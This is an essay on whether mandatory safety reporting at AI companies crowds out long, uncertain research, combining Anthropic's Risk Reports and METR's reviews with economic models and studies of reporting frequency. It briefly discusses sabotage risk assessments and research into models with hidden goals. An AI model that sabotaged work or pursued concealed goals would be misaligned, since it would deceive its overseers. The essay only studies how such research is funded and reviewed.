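Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, is built around Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for future safety work. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the August 2026 Risk Report covers current capabilities, observed behavior and safeguards for each type of risk, then discusses the future and recommendations for the industry. It covers the period up to July 15, and thezvi remarks that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

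A roadmap is the most natural place for a company to promise uncertain research, because its goals can be years away and needn't concern any particular model. Whether outsiders can hold the company to a goal depends on its wording. If the company promises to run a fixed set of alignment tests on every new model before employees can use it, starting in June, an auditor with access to its records could check that in an afternoon. If it promises to understand whether models have hidden goals, it could say in June that it had made good progress, and an auditor would have no agreed way to check the claim. The company could make the second promise easier to judge by committing specific resources, such as ten researchers for two years, or by asking outsiders to plant hidden goals in test models and counting how many its researchers find. Planting hidden goals would turn part of the research into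 a scored exercise, which might improve the research or narrow it too much.

Companies can also promise more in voluntary documents than they would risk promising in legal ones, because SB 53 makes them comply with the frameworks they publish. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on models used internally. He also criticized version 3 of the main policy for dropping Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. thezvi, who covered the exchange, says Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

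The dropped commitment might have done more to encourage uncertain research than any report. If a company can't release a model until it can show that the model has no dangerous hidden goals, next year's revenue depends on research into hidden goals. Without the commitment, that research is optional. The European code keeps a weaker version of this incentive. Signatories may proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for that judgment.

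OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are built around capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, such as the ability to give serious help with a biological weapon, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. Companies therefore have a steady need for tests that detect when a model reaches a threshold and for safeguards that work once it does. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Its main provisions concern oversight rather than how much research a company does.

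### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has let METR review unredacted versions of several of its reports. In the first, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

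METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11, 2026, and another that Anthropic shared on March 3. The timing suggests that METR's comments prompted at least some of the changes between them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the March version generally presented its evidence clearly, though it wanted more analysis in places. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

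METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's broader February Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on the staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse. METR also objected to how the survey framed its questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people a single answer moves the result by five percentage points.

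METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might dangerously speed up research well before it could do that.

METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. By then METR had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the argument inadequate.

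This is fairly good evidence that outside review catches mistakes that a company's own staff miss. Most of METR's suggested remedies were better measurements, such as a larger survey with more detailed answers, and earlier indicators of AI progress. These are sensible, and a company that adopts them will do more measurable work. A reviewer who wants to know whether today's model is dangerous has little reason to ask how a three-year research program is going.

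Outside review also isn't guaranteed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August edition.

Outsiders can also carry out assessments themselves. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Assessing four companies over the same period makes it harder for any one of them to choose a flattering method. Anthropic has since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They might notice that a team had quietly dropped a long research project, which readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports probably would not. But they would do so only if asked to look at research priorities as well as models, and they would need the freedom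 to publish their findings. The European code offers some protection to outside evaluators who test models already on the market, because companies can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### Do the duties take researchers away?

The argument for mandatory reporting is that it protects work that a company might skip under commercial pressure. If a launch is due on March 15 and the tests need until March 29, a legal expectation of 20 business days for testing gives the safety team a stronger argument than an appeal to good intentions. The code weakens this protection a little by letting a company deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith.

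Critics worry that the duties take up the time of researchers who are already scarce. The code's standards for evaluation teams partly support this concern. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, three years of experience in the field, and having designed a widely used test. People with these qualifications are also among those best able to study hidden goals in AI models.

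No one seems to have published a measurement of the staff time these duties take. Amodei listed Anthropic's many reports and long model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results) among things that had been commercially costly for the company, but he did not say how many hours or people they required.

If a company assigned five people to each of the European code's four risks for 20 working days, one full assessment would take 400 working days, or a little under two years of one person's time. Four assessments a year would occupy about seven people full-time, which is a little over 1% of a safety staff of 500 but about a seventh of a staff of 50. These figures are invented to give a sense of scale, and they leave out writing, audits and incident reports.

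Companies were already doing much of this work, so the law caused only part of it. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets companies put the required information in the model cards they already produce. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the European code in detail with what companies had already committed to or were doing.

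The effect of reporting requirements on research depends more on who does the extra work than on how much of it there is. Lawyers and technical writers can prepare a statement of ownership or a summary of a framework without taking anyone away from research. But designing a new test for deception may require someone who is also needed for an eighteen-month study, forcing the company to choose between them. A company could help show whether reporting draws people away from research by publishing how many people joined its testing teams each year and what they had worked on before.

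The closest thing to direct testimony about this problem comes from the regulator's side. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the European code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said they "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines", so nobody had the job of studying what was happening at the frontier of AI. They recommended a separate foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work, and did not suggest removing the deadlines. A developer could similarly protect its uncertain research by giving it to a team that has no reports to write.

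## Models of effort when only some results can be measured

More than thirty years ago, economists worked out why it might help to give uncertain research to a team that doesn't have to write reports. Their models have a manager (the principal) and a worker (the agent) who decides how to spend her time. The models leave out most of what goes on in a laboratory, but it's easy to see which assumption leads to which conclusion, so we can ask whether AI companies meet the assumptions.

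### One researcher, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach what was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both sides could be right, because the reward affects how teachers divide their time as well as how much they work.

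A safety researcher might face a similar choice. Suppose she can spend her time testing how often a model refuses harmful requests (task 1) or looking for hidden goals in its activations (task 2). Her manager wants both but can measure only her work on task 1, through a noisy score. The manager pays her a fixed salary plus b for each point of the score.

The researcher does task 1 until another hour would cost her more, in effort, than the reward for it. She gets no reward for task 2, but she likes the work up to a point, so she does some anyway. Given how she will respond, the best reward for the manager to offer is:

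b = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

- B1 and B2 are the benefits to the company of a little more effort on task 1 and on task 2.
- C11 measures how quickly another hour on task 1 becomes more costly to the researcher as she does more of task 1. C22 is the same for task 2.
- C12 measures how much an extra hour on one task raises the cost to her of another hour on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for her time and energy, and negative if doing one makes the other easier.
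- r is how much she dislikes risk to her income, and s² is the variance of the random error in her score.

The top of the fraction is the net benefit of another hour of testing. That hour takes C12/C22 hours, each worth B2, away from the search for hidden goals. The bottom of the fraction lowers the reward when the score is noisy or the researcher dislikes risk, because a larger reward would make more of her pay depend on luck. It also lowers the reward if her effort barely responds to money.

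Suppose B1 is 2, B2 is 3, and C11, C22 and r·s² are all 1. If the tasks don't compete, C12 is zero and the best reward is 1. If C12 is 0.5, an hour of testing displaces half an hour of research worth 1.5, and the best reward falls to about 0.29. If C12 is two-thirds, the displaced research is worth as much as the testing, and the best reward is zero. Above that, the formula gives a negative reward, so the manager should penalize good scores. But a researcher who can lower her score without any loss to herself would do so to avoid the penalty, and the manager would then do best to offer no reward.

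A more accurate score doesn't solve this problem. If the score has no error, the denominator is 1, but the numerator is still zero when C12 is two-thirds, so a company with a flawless refusal test might still do best not to reward anyone for the results.

In the extreme case, the researcher cares about her total hours but not how she divides them between tasks. Any reward for testing then moves all her time to testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the company gains nothing without the unmeasured task, a fixed salary is best even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The conclusion reverses if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, someone who runs tests sees odd behavior, which might give her ideas about where to look for hidden goals. If C12 were −0.5 in the example, the best reward would be 2.

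The reward can also be chips, new hires or a director's attention, which a team leader may care about more than money. A company that pays everyone a flat salary could still reward measurable work heavily if it gives the most chips to the teams with the best measured results.

### Separate jobs

Holmström and Milgrom also consider a manager who can divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. The best arrangement gives one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. The manager can then reward the second worker strongly, because she has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. In *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1988), Holmström applied similar reasoning to whole companies. He argued that mixing innovation with routine work is especially costly, which might help explain why small firms seem to produce more than their share of important innovations,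 though he accepted that this pattern is debatable.

The evidence for these models comes mostly from ordinary businesses. For example, when it was hard to measure what each person sold, electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives on commission. That fits the theory, but selling components is very different from studying activations, so the finding may not apply to safety research.

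Separation also has limits in AI companies. The model assumes that a manager can group tasks freely, but some projects include both uncertain research and measurable work. More importantly, a research director who divides chips between two separate teams still has to choose between the two kinds of work. If investors and regulators respond mainly to test results, the director has the same incentive to favor measurable work as the researcher in the original model. A separate team therefore protects uncertain research only if its budget is also protected.

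### Ten researchers and the calendar

In the formula, the manager never learns anything about task 2. In practice, uncertain research sometimes produces visible results, but they may arrive after the review. An invented example shows how much this timing can matter.

Suppose ten researchers each have an independent 10% chance every year of getting a result worth 30, so each produces 3 a year on average. Measurable work would produce 2 per person every year for certain. The uncertain research is worth more on average, at 30 a year for the team compared with 20, but the team will often have no results to report. The chance that all ten get no result is about 35% in a year (0.9 to the power of 10), 77% in a quarter, and 4% in three years.

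The model now adds a manager. At the end of each review cycle, the manager permanently moves any team without a result in that cycle to measurable work. The table shows what happens to 100 teams under this rule.

| Review cycle | Chance that a team has no result in one cycle | Teams still doing uncertain research after three years | Average output per team over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 77% | 0 | 63 |
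| One year | 35% | 28 | 81 |
| Three years | 4% | 96 | 90 |

A team that did measurable work from the start would produce 60 over the three years. With quarterly reviews, the company gets hardly more than that, even though every team began with the more valuable work. This can happen even if the manager doesn't dislike uncertain research, because the same rule applies to every team and those doing measurable work always pass.

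The size of the group under review matters as much as the length of the reporting cycle. Forty researchers are as likely to go a quarter without results as ten researchers are to go a year without them. A company that has to report every quarter could therefore keep more of its uncertain research by judging a whole department's results together.

### Investors who aren't fooled

The manager in this example is making a mistake, which shareholders might correct. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains why managers may favor current results even when investors fully understand what the managers are doing.

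In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part due to luck. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast future earnings. A manager can raise this year's earnings by skipping a worthwhile investment, at the cost of lower earnings next year, and investors can't see how much she does this. The manager cares about the current share price, perhaps because she will sell some of her shares, someone might take over the company, or the company will need to issue new stock.

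If investors believed that no one inflated earnings, every manager could raise her share price by inflating hers. So investors expect some inflation and discount the earnings they see. But a manager who refuses to inflate then looks worse than she is, because investors discount her earnings too, so she inflates them like everyone else. Share prices are right on average, but the inflation leaves companies worth less than they could be. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

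The manager keeps cutting investment until one more dollar of earnings today would cost this much next year:

(1 + i)/(1 − π) × (1 + π·a/i)

Here i is the return that shareholders require, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that she will sell at today's price, and a is how much investors raise their forecast of each future year's earnings when current earnings rise by a dollar. If π is zero, she will give up at most 1 + i dollars next year to report one more dollar today, which is the right amount. But if i and π are both 10% and a is 0.2, she will give up as much as $1.47. In effect, she rejects any project that returns less than 47%, although shareholders require only 10%.

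This applies only to investments that outsiders can't identify. Stein expects managers not to cut spending that shows up clearly in the accounts, such as a new factory. Safety research at AI companies seems to be one of the investments outsiders can't identify, since Anthropic's filing gave no figure for it. Even a published total wouldn't show how much went to the uncertain part of the research.

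Stein describes a case in which an accounting rule may have affected research. In the early 1980s the chipmaker Analog Devices invested in small technology firms whose losses did not appear in its income statement. A 1985 rule change required it to include those losses. Its investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. The company may have had other reasons to cut back, but it cut the investments whose losses had just begun to reduce its reported profits.

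Start-ups should feel less of this pressure. If a company's value depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so a is close to zero. AI companies are young, but the reported fall in Anthropic's valuation before its share sale suggests that investors don't treat them this way. The emphasis can also shift between goals such as growth and profit margins. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between these two as a multitask problem and focus on how it interacts with the way the stock market values the company.

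It's hard to say how large π is for Anthropic. The founders' voting control lowers it by making a hostile takeover very unlikely. But π is higher because employees want to sell shares and the company may need more money to meet its commitments to suppliers.

The economist Michael Jensen argued, to the contrary, that market pressure stops managers from spending shareholders' money on projects they happen to like. Stein accepts that pressure can do this, but doubts that it removes only the bad projects when managers know more than investors. Both views are plausible for safety research. A director might keep funding a program for six years because she started it, or she might be the only person who knows why it is worth continuing.

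### Rewarding late success

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks how a company should pay someone to try a new method. His model has two periods. In each, the worker can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new method. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the old one.

Suppose a familiar method works 50% of the time. A new one has a 40% chance of working, which rises to 80% if it works the first time. Someone who tries the new method, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 0.4 successes in the first period and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.62, in the second. That makes 1.02 in total, compared with 1 from using the familiar method twice. Trying the new method is slightly better overall, but a manager who compared the two after the first period would see an average of 0.4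 successes from the new method and 0.5 from the familiar one.

A reward for early success pushes the worker towards the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed early. Manso finds that the best contract for exploration pays nothing for success in the first period and pays for success in the second, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may pay for early failure, since failing is good evidence that the worker tried something new. The later reward stops the worker from shirking and collecting the payment for failure.

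A series of one-period contracts can't reproduce this. If the worker finds the new method sufficiently harder than the old one, they won't get her to explore. Otherwise they can work, but the company pays more for the same exploration. So the company has to commit in advance. A researcher has little reason to rely on a promise to tolerate a first year without results if next year's manager can cancel her project.

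The threat of ending a project discourages shirking, because someone who does nothing will probably fail, but it also makes the new method riskier to try. Which effect is stronger depends on how burdensome the researcher finds exploring. Other economists have tested parts of the theory in experiments and found some support.

Manso also concludes that timely feedback is essential for exploration. This is compatible with his case for long contracts because a review can provide information without deciding anyone's future. In the ten-researcher example, quarterly reviews do damage only because the manager closes teams after them. If the manager and the researchers only discussed what had gone wrong, the reviews might help the researchers drop a bad approach sooner.

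### How well the models fit AI companies

Many safety researchers care about safety itself, which weakens some of the predictions. In the multitask model, someone who likes her work will do a reasonable amount of it for a fixed salary, and within limits she will divide her time as her manager asks. In the exploration model, a researcher who would much rather try new methods than repeat old ones may explore even under short contracts. So we shouldn't expect many researchers who care about hidden goals to switch to testing for a bonus.

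A sense of mission has much less effect on how managers allocate staff and chips. It might even make researchers easier to reassign, because those who care about safety can see the point of helping with pre-launch tests. If that's right, managers are likely to drive most shifts towards measurable work, and researchers are likely to complain more about reassignments and lost computing power than about pay.

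Uncertain research is also partly measurable. A team may rule out a promising idea, or find a goal that colleagues have planted in a small model, long before it has anything that would help with a real model. Suppose the team of ten has a partial finding like this in 60% of quarters, regardless of whether it has a full result. The chance that it has nothing to show for a quarter then falls from 77% to 31%.

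Holmström shows how a company can use such evidence. The riskier a project is, the less the company should reward its outcome and the more it should invest in observing the work directly. A company that tolerates failure should therefore supervise more closely. But the supervisor must be able to tell a useful dead end from wasted work, and investors and most regulators can't. Making a team's survival depend on partial findings is also risky, because the team may then choose projects that reliably produce them.

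The most serious objection to the ten-researcher example is that it contains no bad projects, so the manager was wrong to close any team. Suppose that one team in five is pursuing an idea that can't work, and nobody knows which. Annual reviews then produce an average output of 73 over three years, slightly more than the 72 from three-year reviews, because they move some people out of hopeless projects two years earlier. Quarterly reviews still produce only 62. If half the ideas can't work, three-year reviews produce only 45, well below the 60 from measurable work alone.

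A manager could do better than any of these rules by updating the probability that a team's idea is sound. If one idea in five is bad, a quarter without results lowers that probability from 80% to 75%. The team's expected output is then about 23 a year, compared with 20 from measurable work, so closing it would be a mistake. After a year without results, the probability is 58% and the expected output is a little below 20. Funding another year could still be worthwhile, since a sound idea would go on producing 30 a year. After two years without results, the probability is only 33%, and the manager should probably stop unless the program could run for many more years. A team that has already had one result shouldn't have to close after a year without any, because it has shown that its idea works.

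So the argument for longer cycles depends on how many long projects are hopeless, which is hard to estimate for AI safety research because few programs have run long enough to judge. These calculations support reviewing long projects about once a year much better than they support never reviewing them.

The models also assume that the company itself would benefit from the work its managers neglect. In the multitask example, the best reward for testing was 0.29 when research into hidden goals was worth 3 to the company. If most of the benefit goes to other people and the research is worth only 0.5 to the company, the best reward for testing rises to 1. Neglecting the research is then in the company's own interest, and neither better contracts nor more patient investors would change its decision.

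### Safety that benefits other companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem in an AI supply chain. Companies make their own decisions in this model, whereas a regulator divides the computing power in Gan's. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost, not the provider.

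The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides whether to do more safety training on its own data, and competes for customers. The provider has some reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents. But the firms negotiate the fee after the provider has spent the money, and the provider gets only part of the gain.

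Suppose an extra round of safety training would cost the provider $1 million and save each of ten firms $150,000. The training is worth doing because the total saving is $1.5 million. But a provider that captures half the saving gets only $750,000, so it won't do the training. All eleven companies could be better off if the firms agreed in advance to share the cost, but each firm negotiates separately. The shortfall in training can be larger than the provider's share suggests. In one version of the model, a provider that captures half the saving does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the industry's total profit.

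The firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. Competition for customers can also raise the provider's incentive to invest, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest. In the model, a legal minimum for safety would raise investment, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market. Subsidies would avoid that risk, but the public would pay for them.

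The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become predictably less frequent as providers add safety training data. It therefore applies to measurable safety work, where a provider can show customers what the extra training achieved. The provider may still do too little of this work, and it has even less reason to fund research into hidden goals, because customers can't see the benefits of that research.

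## Experiments and company studies from outside AI

Economists have tested many of these predictions on students, factory workers, biologists and listed companies, though apparently never on AI safety researchers. In an experiment, economists choose who works under which rules, so they can be fairly sure what caused a difference in behavior, but the tasks are usually simple. Studies of working scientists and companies cover real research but have to compare groups that may have differed from the start.

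### Lemonade stands

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested Manso's theory of exploration with an experiment in which 379 people ran simulated lemonade stands. In each of 20 rounds, they chose a location, a price and a recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried selling anywhere else. The school was the best location, but customers there wanted a cheaper and sweeter drink, so someone who moved the stand without changing much else would earn less at first.

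Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes:

| Pay scheme | People | First 10 rounds spent outside the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 82% | Over 80% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, but the game stops after round 10 if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
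| The same, with a payment if the game stops early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Many of the people who earned a share of profits starting in the first round stayed in the business district and adjusted the recipe. Delaying the profit share doubled the proportion of people who ended at the school and raised average profits by about 16%, even though the people whose share was delayed earned less themselves.

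People on a fixed wage could explore without risk, but they did it less carefully, and only 55% kept good notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those with the delayed reward. They still found the school more often than people rewarded from the start, though that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports delaying rewards more strongly than removing them.

The fourth group faced something like a review that can close a project. Anyone who earned too little in the first ten rounds had to stop, and the previous manager's strategy earned enough to continue. People in this group explored about as little as those rewarded from the first round, so the threat of being stopped early cancelled the benefit of a delayed reward.

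Paying people whose game stopped early seemed to help, but this result is less certain because the last column of the table leaves out everyone whose game had stopped. When Ederer and Manso counted all players' locations after round ten, the effect of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

The game also favours exploring, because its designers included a better location for players to find. A second experiment with 30 people dealt with this partly by varying the odds. Over two periods, each person could prospect on a familiar mountain, which paid off half the time, or on an unfamiliar one, which either always paid off or never did. They could also stay at home, which cost them nothing. When the unfamiliar mountain had a 35% chance of always paying off, 24 people tried it first if only the second period counted towards their pay, compared with 9 if both periods counted. The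 employer's expected profit was slightly higher when only the second period counted, at 91 compared with 87.

When the chance was only 5%, the delayed reward did worse, with an expected profit of 59 compared with 76. Seventeen of the 30 people stayed at home in the first period because they had no good reason to explore and would earn nothing for ordinary work. This fits the earlier calculations about hopeless projects, and it also means that a patient company may just be paying people to do very little.

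Both experiments took about an hour and paid participants $24 to $33 on average. No participant had spent years on a theory they wanted to be true. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed that trial as ongoing in March 2026.

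### Factory workers

Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied people doing their normal jobs in Chinese factories (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2018). Managers could see how much each worker produced but not how good it was. The economists introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without telling the workers. They had more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers.

The effect of the bonus depended on how the factory already paid people. Workers on a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a fixed amount for each item, produced only slightly more, with no detectable change in quality, presumably because they had been putting quantity first before the bonus.

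Salaried safety researchers are more like the flat-wage workers. If the result carries over, the first score a company attaches to a team's work will do more damage than later ones. A testing team that already prepares results for every launch might hardly notice another report to a regulator, but a team studying hidden goals in a model's activations could change its work a lot when it gets its first quarterly target.

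The comparison is limited because the factory bonus paid each worker for their own output, whereas reporting pressure in an AI company probably works mainly through chips, hiring and reassignments. An inspector can also check a finished product on the spot, which is not yet possible when verifying a finding about a model's goals.

Evidence on creative work is more mixed. *Incentive Contract Design and Employee-Initiated Innovation*, a field study of employees' own ideas, found that variable pay for standard tasks discouraged broad ideas but not ideas about the tasks themselves. On that evidence, someone rewarded for refusal tests would keep suggesting better ones but might stop asking whether refusals are the right thing to test. However, *The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time* describes an experiment in which people paid for the quantity of their ideas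 produced more highly creative ideas in a later stage than people on fixed pay. They seem to have made more progress on the task while trying to produce many ideas. This resembles the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where doing one task makes the other easier, and it suggests that measured work may not always crowd out the rest.

### Scientists with patient funders

The best evidence about actual research comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. According to Slate, they followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The scientists in the main comparison group had won prestigious early-career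 prizes.

The institute funds people rather than projects and encourages them to change direction. Its appointments last five years, while a standard NIH grant, known as an R01, lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project. The reviews differ more than the length of funding. The institute's first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets two more years of reduced funding, whereas an NIH scientist who fails to renew a grant loses the money. The two years of reduced funding resemble the payment to lemonade sellers whose game stopped early.

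Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the institute's patient funding raised a scientist's total output of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Scientists with this funding also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less, after adjusting for age, than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

The increase in flops is weaker evidence of greater risk-taking than economists often assume. If a scientist publishes 39% more papers and 35% more flops, the share of papers that flop has hardly changed, while the share that become major hits has risen by about 40%. Taking more risks should increase both shares. These comparisons are rough because the percentages come from separate estimates, but the pattern looks at least as much like the result of the institute giving good scientists more money, or picking better scientists in the first place.

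The main problem with the study is selection, because the institute looks for people who are about to do outstanding work. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the institute's appointees, but the selection panel also reads proposals and interviews candidates, so it might spot promise that a publication record doesn't show. The appointment also brings prestige, which may itself attract citations. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and points out that the institute funds a narrow elite, so the results might not hold for scientists in general.

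That last objection is weaker for AI safety, because the leading companies also hire from a small elite. But the selection problem would be just as serious. If a company gave its five best interpretability researchers three years of freedom and they did brilliant work, we wouldn't know whether the freedom was the reason.

### Companies that had to report more often

American regulators replaced annual company reports with half-yearly ones in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970, according to the Cato Institute's *Too Much Information*. Some companies were already reporting that often, so the rules changed nothing for them. *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared changes in investment at companies that started reporting more often with changes over the same years at companies that didn't. A recession that hit both groups equally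 would not affect the result.

They found that investment fell sharply at the companies that had to report more often. The annual decline equaled 1.5% to 1.9% of a company's total assets. The average company invested about 9% of its assets, so this was roughly a sixth to a fifth of its investment. Efficiency and sales growth also declined afterwards, which suggests that many of the lost investments were good ones, though some may have been wasteful.

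The result doesn't fit well with Stein's model, in which managers cut spending that investors can't identify and spare visible items such as factories, because these companies cut ordinary capital investment. Investors in the 1950s may have had too little information to tell a good factory from a bad one, in which case even factories were only partly visible to them. The study also doesn't measure research.

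Fu, Kraft and colleagues (2020) found in *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* that companies that began to report more often went on to obtain about 1.9 fewer patents a year, and that other companies cited their patents less. Other companies in the same industry showed no significant net change. However, Bayes Business School's press release, *Higher frequency of financial reporting hinders corporate innovation*, describes both companies that had to report more often and companies that chose to. A company might choose to report more often because it was maturing and had fewer inventions ahead of it, so the forced changes are better evidence of the effect of reporting.

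More frequent reports might also discourage innovation by giving information to competitors. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2021), in *Reporting regulation and corporate innovation*, studied European rules that forced companies above certain sizes to publish their accounts. Fewer companies in each industry innovated, but total spending on innovation didn't fall, because a few large companies did more. The researchers think that smaller companies lost the advantage of secrecy. But in AI safety, a company that learns from a rival's report how to detect hidden goals may save a year of work, which would make everyone safer. Disclosure still reduces the first company's reward for the discovery, but the public gains more than it would from the disclosure of a new kind of chip.

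### Why Britain looks different

British listed companies had to report quarterly instead of half-yearly from 2007 to 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found that neither the start nor the end of this requirement materially affected investment. The rule mainly led more analysts to follow the companies and forecast their earnings more accurately. Companies that returned to half-yearly reports didn't spend more on research either, according to a Wall Street Journal editorial quoted in The D&O Diary's *SEC Proposes Allowing Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

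The content of the reports may explain some of the difference from America. A later paper, *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021), describes the British requirement as less burdensome. It let companies give more of their information in words. A manager who can write that business is going roughly as planned has less reason to cancel a project than one who must publish a profit figure and explain why it is two cents below the forecast.

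The two countries also changed their rules decades apart. In 1955, an extra report might have given investors much of what they learned about a company that year. By 2007, investors had analysts, conference calls and constant news, so an extra report added less pressure. The British rule also arrived just before the financial crisis, which changed investment so much that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

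The end of the British rule is an even weaker test. According to Stout's *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*, fewer than 10% of companies stopped their quarterly reports, and the rest continued because investors still wanted them. The companies that stopped chose to, and may already have had patient shareholders. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies choose half-yearly reports (Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies in Lieu of Quarterly Reporting*, 2026). If American companies behave like British ones, most would keep reporting quarterly.

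Total investment might also be the wrong measure. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research before and after a rule change, but moves $40 million from eight-year projects to one-year projects. A study of research spending would find no effect, although the company had done what critics of quarterly reporting fear. Patents would probably reveal some of the shift, which might be one reason Fu and colleagues found an effect. The British results are good evidence that light quarterly reports don't make modern companies invest much less, but they provide little evidence about which projects those companies choose.

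For AI companies, this suggests that the form of a report matters as well as its frequency. A risk report that describes a long project in two paragraphs may put less pressure on the project than a table in which the project's row is empty. But vague paragraphs also make it easy to hide a failed project.

### What changes after a company goes public

It's hard to tell how a stock market listing affects a company's research, because companies choose when to list. A company might wait until it has a great invention to show investors, and its later inventions would then look worse even if listing had no effect. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) dealt with this by studying only companies that had applied to list, some of which went through with it and some of which withdrew.

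Companies that withdrew their plans to list might still have been weaker than those that went ahead, so Bernstein compared companies whose filings were followed by a fall in the NASDAQ index with companies whose filings weren't. A fall in the weeks after filing makes a company more likely to withdraw, but it shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of the company's research years later. This let him estimate the effect of the listing itself.

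In the five years after companies listed on the stock market, the quality of their patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). A 2011 draft put the decline at 50%. Companies that stayed private continued much as before. Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and the inventors who stayed produced less. But the companies also hired new people and bought inventions from outside, which made up for some of the loss.

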